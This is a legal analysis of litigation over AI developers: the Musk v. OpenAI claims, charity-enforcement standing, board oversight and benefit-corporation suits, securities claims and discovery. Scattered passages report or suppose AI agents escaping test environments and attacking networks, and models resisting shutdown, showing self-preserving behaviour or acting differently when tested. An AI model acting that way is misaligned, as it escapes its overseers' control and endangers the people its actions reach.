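| False advertising under California law | Judge dismissed it in May 2025 | Musk had helped write the public statements he complained of |
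| Self-dealing and breach of duty, brought on OpenAI's behalf | Judge dismissed them in March and May 2025 | Musk and Zilis had no right to sue in OpenAI's name |
| Racketeering | Judge dismissed it in May 2025, with permission to try again; it did not survive | Starting subsidiaries and developing technology are not racketeering crimes |
| Interference with contract, against Microsoft | Microsoft won it in January 2026 | It depended on the contract claim that Musk had given up |
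| Fraud and constructive fraud | Musk dropped them in April 2026 | His own choice |
| Breach of charitable trust | Reached trial | The parties disputed what terms Musk had attached to his gifts |
| Unjust enrichment, against OpenAI | Reached trial | The parties disputed when Musk learned of the alleged wrong |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of duty, against Microsoft | Reached trial | There was evidence that Microsoft knew about OpenAI's mission and donors |

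The evidence for the fraud claims included what the founders wrote in 2017. That September, during an argument over how to raise more money, Musk told the others to stay a nonprofit or go and do something on their own. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent similar assurances. But after a meeting that November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if three months later they became a b-corp, a type of for-profit company, "then it was a lie". OpenAI argued that enthusiasm is a feeling and can't be a false statement of fact. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read Brockman's notes as evidence of intent to deceive, and she let the claims go ahead.

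Musk then asked to drop both fraud claims, and the judge agreed on 24 April 2026, just before the trial (Mealey's, *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial*, 2026). He may have lost little by dropping them, because to win he had to prove that he reasonably believed the assurances, and he had testified that in 2017 he already suspected he was being "swindled". A fraud verdict can bring punitive damages, but at a hearing in March the judge had seemed unlikely to allow them, according to Local News Matters.

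With the fraud claims gone, the case was mostly about what OpenAI had done with charitable assets. The claim against Microsoft could have mattered to anyone who funds a charity's move into business. In early 2018, the year before Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

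### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

The state's attorney general is mainly responsible for suing, because the public can't sue as a single plaintiff, and charities would spend their donations on lawyers if any member of the public could sue. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code also lets the corporation itself sue, as well as its officers and directors, anyone the attorney general authorises (a relator), and anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets. A reversionary interest is a right to get a gift back if the charity breaks the gift's terms.

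OpenAI argued that Musk fit none of these categories. He had left the board in 2018, and the attorney general had refused to make him a relator. He had told the court that he kept no reversionary interest, and by October 2025 he had abandoned his contract claim. OpenAI also argued that section 5142 covers only corporations formed in California, and OpenAI was formed in Delaware.

Musk used older case law to get past the limits on who can sue a charity. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued because it was turning into a conventional medical school. Until then, only the attorney general could have brought such a case. The California Supreme Court let the trustees sue, reasoning that an attorney general can't watch every charity and that a charity has too few trustees for them to overwhelm it with lawsuits. The court also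 extended the right to sue to others with a "sufficient special interest".

Whether a donor has such an interest is disputed. Judges take much of their trust law from the *Restatement of Trusts*, which belongs to the same series as the one on unfair competition. The second edition, from 1959, did not allow people to sue to enforce a charitable trust merely because they had set it up, but the third edition, from 2012, did. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change and cited *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), in which an appeals court called it well established that a person who sets up a charitable trust needs a reversionary interest to sue to enforce it.

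Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk. She reasoned that California courts had based their rule on the second edition and now consulted the third, but didn't have to adopt the third phrase by phrase. She also relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), which involved a donor that had funded a surgery professorship at UCLA. The court let the donor sue even though, if UCLA broke the gift's conditions, the money would go to another University of California medical school rather than back to the donor. She applied section 5142 to OpenAI because its main office, activities and charitable assets were in California.

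Another difficulty was that Musk had not paid most of the money to OpenAI directly. Some went through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax status, and some through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes a tax deduction at once, gives up ownership, and can only advise the charity on where to send the money. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court held that such a donor could not sue over the fund's fees. OpenAI argued that Musk had likewise given up any interest in the money before it arrived.

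Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* because the donor in that case was complaining about fees, on which he had no right to advise. Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI, which they did, and he was suing the recipient for breaking the terms. She added that a contrary ruling would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. The result is sensible, since a court can infer very little about what OpenAI promised a donor from his choice of tax vehicle.

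Other donors shouldn't rely too heavily on the ruling, because California courts need not follow a federal judge's interpretation of state law, and *Patton* supports the opposite conclusion. A sitting director is a safer plaintiff. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing the seat. Under Gonzalez Rogers's reading of section 5142, the directors who fired Altman in November 2023 could have sued over OpenAI's mission that week, but none did.

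### The former employees' brief

Employees are not among the people who can sue, although some joined OpenAI because of its mission. OpenAI cited California authority that knowledge, skill and labour are not property that can be held in trust. Under that authority, if an engineer turned down a better-paid job to work on safe AI, her work would not make her a donor for the purpose of suing.

On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025). An amicus brief lets people outside a case offer the judge information or arguments, and the former employees claimed no right to damages. They argued that ending the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI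 Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

Their brief linked charity law to safety more directly than Musk's legal claims did. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit structure to recruit and keep staff, and they warned that a company answerable to shareholders would be tempted to cut corners on safety. Such a company would also have little reason to keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

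Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote to her May 2025 order, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues in the motions. Her refusal is hard to fault, because on a motion to dismiss the court already treats the allegations as true, so twelve more people supporting Musk's could not have changed the outcome. Their memories of what OpenAI had told its staff would have been useful later as testimony, so insiders who want to affect a case like this one do better to testify than to file a brief.

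Less than two weeks after the filing, Lessig and others, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter opposing the restructuring, Fortune reported. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could enforce OpenAI's purpose without anyone's permission.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI mainly replied that Musk had attached no binding condition to his gifts. Its tax filings and audited accounts showed no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and never objected. The only restrictions his lawyers could name were OpenAI's own public commitments. Under the third *Restatement*, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a separate trust.

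Musk said he had set two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers did not think it mattered that these terms matched what OpenAI already said about itself. She noted that a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research. She left the jury to decide whether Musk had actually set the terms.

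OpenAI argued that Musk was the wrong person to bring this claim. The attorney general could still have brought it, so winning this point would not have freed OpenAI from its duty. In its own motion, OpenAI cited *Pacific Home* for the rule that a charity holds all its assets for its stated purposes.

OpenAI could also reply by pointing to Musk's own history. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", and he had wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive. According to Gold and Delouya, in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyers said at trial that he had pushed for a for-profit arm and left when he failed to get control of it. This history makes it harder to believe that he gave money on the firm condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, although he had also insisted during those talks that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor". But a donor's change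 of heart can't release assets dedicated to a public cause, just as museum trustees couldn't justify selling paintings merely because their biggest benefactor once suggested it.

OpenAI's last reply was that nothing essential had changed. Its lawyers told the jury that its mission was the same and that a nonprofit board was still in charge. Charity law lets a charity own a business, as many museums own shops, so having a for-profit arm was not a breach in itself, but much depends on the terms. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. It capped investors' profits, but at more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached the cap. Musk's side called the cap illusory. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, and the terms, which the attorneys general of California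 and Delaware had negotiated, left the nonprofit in control.

On paper, OpenAI's best defence was that the nonprofit still had control. But that control does little for the public if the nonprofit's board can't use it. When the directors fired Altman in 2023, he was back within days and most of them were gone. The jury did not have to consider any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late.

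### What the theory covers

Even if Musk had sued in time and won on every point, he would have established only that OpenAI breached duties to stay a nonprofit and to publish its technology, neither of which limits how dangerous a model the company may build.

A nonprofit could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, publish the weights, distribute no profits, and comply with both. A company that took over a charity's code and staff could spend half its budget on safety, tightly control its models, and still be in breach because its investors take the returns. xAI has been a for-profit company from the start and never had charitable assets, so nobody can bring this claim against it, whatever it builds.

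Enforcing the term about open source could even increase the risk from AI. Published weights, like stolen ones, cannot be recalled, so many safety researchers oppose publishing those of the most capable models. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup." Musk's state complaint allowed for this by making an exception for safety, but alleged that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret mainly for commercial reasons. A court enforcing the term would have had to decide which secrets OpenAI was keeping for safety and which for commercial reasons.

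In response to the objection that profit and danger are different things, the former employees argued that seeking profit leads to danger, because a company that owes its investors a return will release models sooner and test them less. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to care who controls OpenAI. However, nonprofit control is a safeguard only if the nonprofit's directors would give up revenue for safety. The founders also concluded in 2017 that donations would never pay for AGI. If they were right, a strictly charitable OpenAI might have been careful but irrelevant, while Google or xAI built the most powerful systems.

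A plaintiff could argue, without raising the question of profit, that a dangerous model breaches the charity's promise to benefit the public. The wording of the promise allows this argument, but judges give a charity's directors wide discretion over how they pursue its purpose, and directors, like experts, can honestly disagree about AI risk. The claim would be much stronger if the charity's own staff had reported that a model was too dangerous to release and the board had released it for the revenue. The plaintiff could then rely on the staff's assessment and would not need a theory about the future of AI.

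Future donors can protect their gifts better than Musk did, at little expense, by putting a specific condition in a signed gift agreement, such as requiring an outside body to test each new model before release. They can also name another charity to receive the money if the lab breaks the condition, as the donor in *L.B. Research* did. A judge could enforce such a term without deciding whether AI threatens humanity. However, the term would apply only to the donated money, and the leading AI developers now raise most of their money from investors.

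## Suing directors, and suing over what investors were told

Investors in an AI developer have rights to sue that donors lack. A shareholder who thinks the directors are neglecting safety can sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Shareholders can also sue over money they lost because the company misled the market about safety. Delaware law governs the directors of both Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm. Federal law covers what companies tell investors.

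### Why courts leave most decisions to the board

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would serve the company. Unless the plaintiff can rebut this, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise.

Suppose the directors of an AI developer read that a new model has a small chance of causing a serious accident. They question the safety team for an afternoon, then vote to release the model because a rival is about to release its own. A judge might privately think this reckless and still dismiss a suit against them. The usual justification is that courts see only the decisions that went badly, and that directors who feared being judged in hindsight would turn down risks worth taking. This is less convincing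 when most of the possible harm falls on people outside the company, but Delaware's courts make no exception for such cases.

Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Directors act in bad faith if they knowingly have the company break the law, even when the profit exceeds the expected fine.

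### The oversight claim

An oversight claim accuses directors of failing in bad faith to monitor a central risk. Lawyers also call it a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they made no attempt to set up a system to inform them of the risk, or if they had a system and deliberately ignored its warnings.

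The plaintiff must show that directors ignored red flags or, as Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) put it, "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". Showing that the oversight system was poor, or that a good one failed, isn't enough. Few of these claims survive a motion to dismiss, but two that did were about physical safety.

The first concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker. A listeria outbreak in early 2015 killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products, close its plants and lay off over a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system at all for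 monitoring food safety.

Blue Bell had followed some food-safety regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the board had monitored food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Managers briefed the directors on general operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety, JD Supra reported. The court considered food safety too important to leave to managers' discretion at a company that sells only ice cream.

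The other case followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let both forms of the claim proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it then ignored red flags until the second. Plaintiffs usually have to ask a judge to infer that directors knew they were failing, but Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* observed that Zurn thought these allegations established that knowledge directly.

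The shareholders also had to justify suing on Boeing's behalf, because a company's board normally decides whether the company sues. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn excused them from asking the board because most of the directors being sued faced a substantial likelihood of liability themselves, but she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The directors settled in November 2021 without any court finding that they had acted in bad faith. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

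### An AI board that ignores incident reports

Suppose an AI developer's directors receive a safety report every quarter. The January report describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that left its test environment and entered another company's server. The April report covers three more such incidents and a staff shortage on the monitoring team. The July report covers eleven incidents. The minutes record only that the board "received" each report. In August an agent disables a hospital network, and the developer pays $3 billion in compensation.

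This board had a reporting system, so a shareholder would have to sue over the ignored warnings. The complaint would need to allege that:

- the shareholder owned stock while the board was ignoring the reports, and still does;
- particular directors saw particular warnings, with dates and, if possible, documents;
- the warnings concerned a risk central to the business, preferably one that involved breaking the law;
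- the directors knew they had to respond and chose not to;
- their inaction cost the company money, and too few of the current directors are impartial enough to decide whether it should sue.

Three quarters of silence would be good evidence of a deliberate choice. It is less certain that the warnings concerned the kind of risk for which directors can be held liable. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 it dismissed an oversight claim over the hacking of SolarWinds, a software company, although the full board had allegedly gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity. The plaintiffs there had not alleged that SolarWinds broke any law, and outside criminals had caused the damage. Harm caused by an AI developer's own agents would be closer to the Blue Bell case, where the harm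 came from the company's own ice cream. But food makers and aircraft manufacturers must comply with detailed safety regulations, and AI developers face far fewer.

New safety statutes therefore strengthen oversight claims, even if they give shareholders no right to sue. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. If directors know their company is ignoring its framework, a plaintiff can accuse them of tolerating a breach of the law.

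The claim would probably fail if the April minutes showed that the directors had discussed the incidents and approved two new engineers, even if two were far too few. Directors have to pay attention, but they don't have to make the company safe. That standard is low, but the Boeing board that the shareholders described would have failed it.

Leading AI developers probably have at least some safety reporting. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). OpenAI also has a safety committee, and has agreed on safety duties with two attorneys general. A plaintiff would have to show that such a committee existed only on paper or that the board ignored its warnings.

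Warnings may also never reach the board. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleged that his supervisor had rejected safety mechanisms and fired him just before he was to present on AI safety to company leaders, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. His suit is an employment case. A shareholder relying on the same facts would have to show that the directors knew of his warnings or had set up no way to hear them.

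The same issue arises over California's November 2026 suit about OpenAI's runaway agents. The state says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that the agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An oversight claim would require directors to have known about the signs, so missing them would not be enough.

None of these accounts describes a ruling on a derivative suit over AI safety. One of the better-known derivative suits involving AI is about divided loyalty. In June 2024 Tesla shareholders accused Musk of moving staff and Nvidia chips from Tesla to his other companies, and accused the board of letting him, according to Euronews' *Tesla shareholders sue Musk for diverting resources to xAI* (2024). A recent safety suit could have attracted little attention, so a search of the Court of Chancery's docket would still be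 useful to anyone planning one.

### The duty to balance, and the price of enforcing it

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's named public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. An argument about existential risk is therefore relevant to how Anthropic's directors balance these interests, which would not be true at an ordinary company.

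But the duty is easy to meet. A decision satisfies it if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and chose something that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that cared a lot about revenue and only a little about safety could pass. Unless the certificate of incorporation says otherwise, directors with no conflict of interest don't act in bad faith merely by striking the balance badly, so a plaintiff who wins is more likely to get an order than damages.

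Only shareholders with enough stock can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Directors must weigh the interests of people who live near a data centre or are threatened by a dangerous model, but those people can't sue if the directors ignore them. Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, as Open Casebook pointed out, but section 367 sets one for suits over a PBC's balancing duty. In the version reproduced in Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), the minimum applied only to derivative suits. In the current version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*, it applies to any kind of action, so shareholders can't avoid it by suing over harm to themselves rather than to the company.

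The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is on a national stock exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock. For a company with a total value of V, the minimum holding is roughly

unlisted: 0.02 × V

listed: the smaller of 0.02 × V and $2 million

Investors valued OpenAI, which is unlisted, at $852 billion in March 2026, making the minimum 2% stake worth about $17 billion. That minimum would rise to $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in its next funding round, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Microsoft could bring such a suit, but an employee with a few million dollars of stock could not.

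Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion. Because the company was listed, shareholders needed only $2 million of stock to sue, or 20,583 shares. Otherwise they would have needed 2% of the shares, worth about $26 billion. A thousand people with 21 shares each could together meet the $2 million minimum.

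Section 327 limits who can use this lower threshold. A shareholder bringing a derivative suit must have owned stock at the time of the decision in question, so people who bought on Nasdaq can't challenge what Anthropic's board did before they bought, but employees who already held shares could. The listing was set to make thousands of people at Anthropic millionaires on paper, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), so a few worried employees might meet the threshold on their own.

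Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out the board, so a suit may be one of the few forms of pressure open to them. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

By its wording, Section 367 applies only to suits over the balancing duty. An oversight claim against OpenAI's directors should therefore need no minimum shareholding, because the duty not to ignore a central risk in bad faith also binds the directors of ordinary companies. A small shareholder would do better to plead oversight, though OpenAI would probably argue that the claim was really about balancing.

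| Developer | Legal form | Listed by December 2026? | Holding needed to sue the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | $2 million for a balancing claim; no minimum for an oversight claim |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC, under a nonprofit's control | No; a listing may come in 2027 | 2% for a balancing claim, about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation; no minimum for an oversight claim |
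| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Ordinary Texas company | Yes, since June 2026 | 3% for any derivative suit, about $53 billion at its offer price |

SpaceX set its minimum under a 2025 Texas law, which lets companies require derivative plaintiffs to own up to 3% of the shares, according to the Texas Lawbook. Few people besides Musk could own that much of SpaceX. Texas directors are also immune unless the plaintiff can show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. xAI was once a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024.

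### What a developer tells investors

Investors can also sue a company for misleading them. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors. They must also show that they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed reliance for widely traded stock, because its price reflects what the company has told the public.

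Suppose a publicly traded AI developer states that it runs every hacking test on machines with no internet connection, but its chief executive knows that a third of those machines are online. An AI agent escapes through one of them, the company admits the truth, and its shares fall from $100 to $80. An investor who bought at $100 has a good claim.

The claim would be much weaker if the company had said only that safety was at the heart of its work, because judges usually treat such phrases as too vague to mislead anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a statement of opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate", can mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undercut it. In a class action, the defendant can also argue that a general assurance had no effect on the share price, so correcting it later can't have caused the price to fall.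 Federal appeals courts disagree over how closely the assurance and the correction must match, according to Dechert's *Securities And Derivative Litigation*.

Stricter rules apply to a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for important errors in the statement even if they were unintentional, and buyers usually needn't prove that they relied on it. Directors and underwriting banks are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

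Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If a serious misstatement about safety came to light and the shares were at $60 when investors sued, damages could reach $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. But investors must trace their shares to the registration statement that contained the misstatement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The Tech Portal reported that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so someone who bought on Nasdaq may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering and not from an employee.

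### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its registration statement, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also said that models might resist being shut down, and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Risks took up about 80 of the 261 main pages in a draft, compared with 38 of 277 for SpaceX, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported. In the draft, Anthropic admitted it has trouble assessing a model's safety if the model may know it is being tested. The company also wrote that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

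These warnings protect Anthropic against claims that it hid the danger. Securities law requires companies to be honest about risk but doesn't require them to reduce it, so a developer can lawfully sell shares after telling investors that its product might end civilisation. However, the same warnings would help a plaintiff with an oversight claim, because directors who signed them could hardly deny that safety is central to Anthropic's business.

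A warning can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Federal courts in California have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for allegedly describing data-security problems this way. Anthropic reduced its risk of such a suit by disclosing that some of its models had already shown "self-preserving" behaviour, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

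Plaintiffs could also compare the filing with what Anthropic's staff say. The State of AI reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) said he thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot". A lawsuit on this basis would be weak, because Hubinger gave his opinion in public two months before the shares were sold, so investors could take it into account, and because Anthropic's directors may honestly disagree with him.

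Investors are suing over AI more often, but for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cited a count of 24 AI-related securities class actions in the first nine months of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025. They mainly concerned exaggerated claims about AI, the cost of building it, and attempts to inflate share prices. Apple, for example, was sued for allegedly promoting a smarter Siri before it had a working version. The review describes no decided case about catastrophic safety, so how courts would treat one is untested.

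SpaceX's bylaws ban investors from bringing class actions in any forum, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Claims under Rule 10b-5 go to private arbitration, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. An investor who lost $5,000 is unlikely to pay for such a case alone. Lawyers expect somebody to challenge the rules in court, Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reported.

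### Whose losses count

Apart from the balancing duty, all these claims are for losses to the company or its investors. The families of those killed on the two Boeing flights got nothing from the $237.5 million settlement and had to bring their own suits. Anthropic's filing likewise warned investors that a safety failure could hurt its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

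This may not matter much for ordinary accidents, because a developer whose agent disables a hospital will lose customers and pay compensation, but it matters a great deal for a catastrophe. Suppose again that there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and that a $500 million safeguard would remove it. The safeguard is worth buying for society, since the expected loss is $1 billion. But shareholders in a company worth $1.3 trillion can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $130 million. Directors who considered only the value of the shares would skip the safeguard.

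Advocates for diversified shareholders have a good reply. Most big investors own shares across the whole market, so they lose money when one company harms the others. Someone with $1,000 in an AI developer and $99,000 in other companies gains $100 if a risky release raises the developer's shares by 10%, but loses $990 if it lowers the other companies' shares by 1%. On this view, directors who serve their shareholders should take the $990 loss into account.

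Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected the argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a suit by a Meta shareholder. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, and needn't protect the rest of their portfolios. The rule is practical because shareholders own different portfolios, and a board can't manage for all of them. Anthropic's founders, for instance, have stakes worth nearly $150 billion in one company.

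A PBC's directors can't dismiss the wider losses so easily, because they must weigh the interests of everyone the company materially affects. Index funds were expected to buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026, bdnews24 reported. They will easily meet the $2 million threshold, and because they hold the whole market, they have a financial reason to care about damage to other companies. But they rarely sue the companies they invest in.

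## Obtaining evidence of danger and getting it admitted

Most of what an AI developer knows about the dangers of its models is in internal test results, incident logs and staff messages. A plaintiff can use a lawsuit to force the developer to hand these over, but must then persuade the judge to let the jury see them. Musk's suit revealed a lot about how OpenAI's leaders treated safety, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not let a leading AI researcher tell the jury that AI could cause a catastrophe.

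### Getting documents, and keeping them secret

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, each side can demand information in discovery, even if it would be inadmissible at trial, as long as it isn't privileged, bears on a claim or defence, and is worth the cost of producing. A plaintiff's choice of claim therefore limits what it can learn about danger. A shareholder who accuses directors of ignoring incident reports can demand the reports. If xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI had survived, xAI could have asked who at OpenAI had opened xAI's files, but probably not whether OpenAI's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

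A plaintiff can ask for documents and can also question witnesses under oath before trial in a deposition, which normally lasts no more than seven hours. If the plaintiff lists topics in advance, such as who approved a model's release and which test results those people had read, the company must send someone prepared to answer on its behalf. Confidential conversations with lawyers are privileged, so a developer that asks its lawyers to investigate an accident can often withhold their report, though not the facts of the accident.

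Developers will object that their documents contain trade secrets, or details that could help somebody cause harm. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which makes the developer produce the documents but limits who may see them. The federal court for Northern California has a model order that lets the other side's lawyers and approved experts inspect source code on a secured computer with no internet connection. An expert who needs to test a dangerous AI model could ask for a similar arrangement.

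A protective order covers what the two sides give each other. Once one of them files a document in court, the public can normally read it unless the judge seals it. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states required compelling reasons for sealing papers filed with a motion that could decide the case. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), where a consumer group had asked to see papers about an alleged vehicle defect, the court extended that rule to any motion closely enough connected to the merits. Protecting a trade secret usually counts as a compelling reason, so a worrying test result may stay sealed if it would also reveal to rivals how the developer built the model.

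Most documents produced in discovery never reach the court file, and a settlement can keep them private for good. In the 1990s, people injured by failing Firestone tyres sued and settled, often on confidential terms, years before federal regulators opened an investigation in 2000. A 1990 Florida law bars judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, but federal law has no general equivalent. A plaintiff who wants to warn the public should therefore negotiate for the right to pass safety information to regulators before agreeing to a protective order.

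### Immunity for whistleblowers

An employee who already has the evidence doesn't have to wait for discovery. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects her from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a sealed court filing, for example when suing her employer for retaliation.

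Suppose an engineer has an internal report that a model tried to break out of its test environment, and suspects that her employer unlawfully hid the incident from the state. The immunity covers her if she sends the report in confidence to the state's attorney general, but not if she emails it to a journalist, however serious the danger. It also doesn't excuse her if she hacked into a computer system to get the report.

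The immunity may not prevent a lawsuit against her either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because nothing yet showed what was in the documents or whether he meant to use them only to report wrongdoing. An employee is safer if she takes only the papers she needs and records why she took them.

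The main gap for someone worried about catastrophe is the requirement of a suspected violation of law, because building a dangerous model isn't in itself illegal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills this gap. It gives large developers reporting duties, so breaching those duties is a violation of law. It also bars them from punishing employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, even if the developer has broken no law. However, it does not expressly give those employees immunity from trade-secret claims.

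### What Musk's suit made public

Musk got past the motions to dismiss, so he could compel OpenAI to produce documents. They included Brockman's private journal, which the court unsealed earlier in 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion and described the entries as deeply personal writings he never meant to publish.

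Gonzalez Rogers required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day, so outsiders could follow the evidence almost as it came in (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026). The documents embarrassed Musk too. In a 2016 email reported by Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial from the courtroom, he told colleagues at his brain-implant company that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move". In other messages, he asked Shivon Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information coming.

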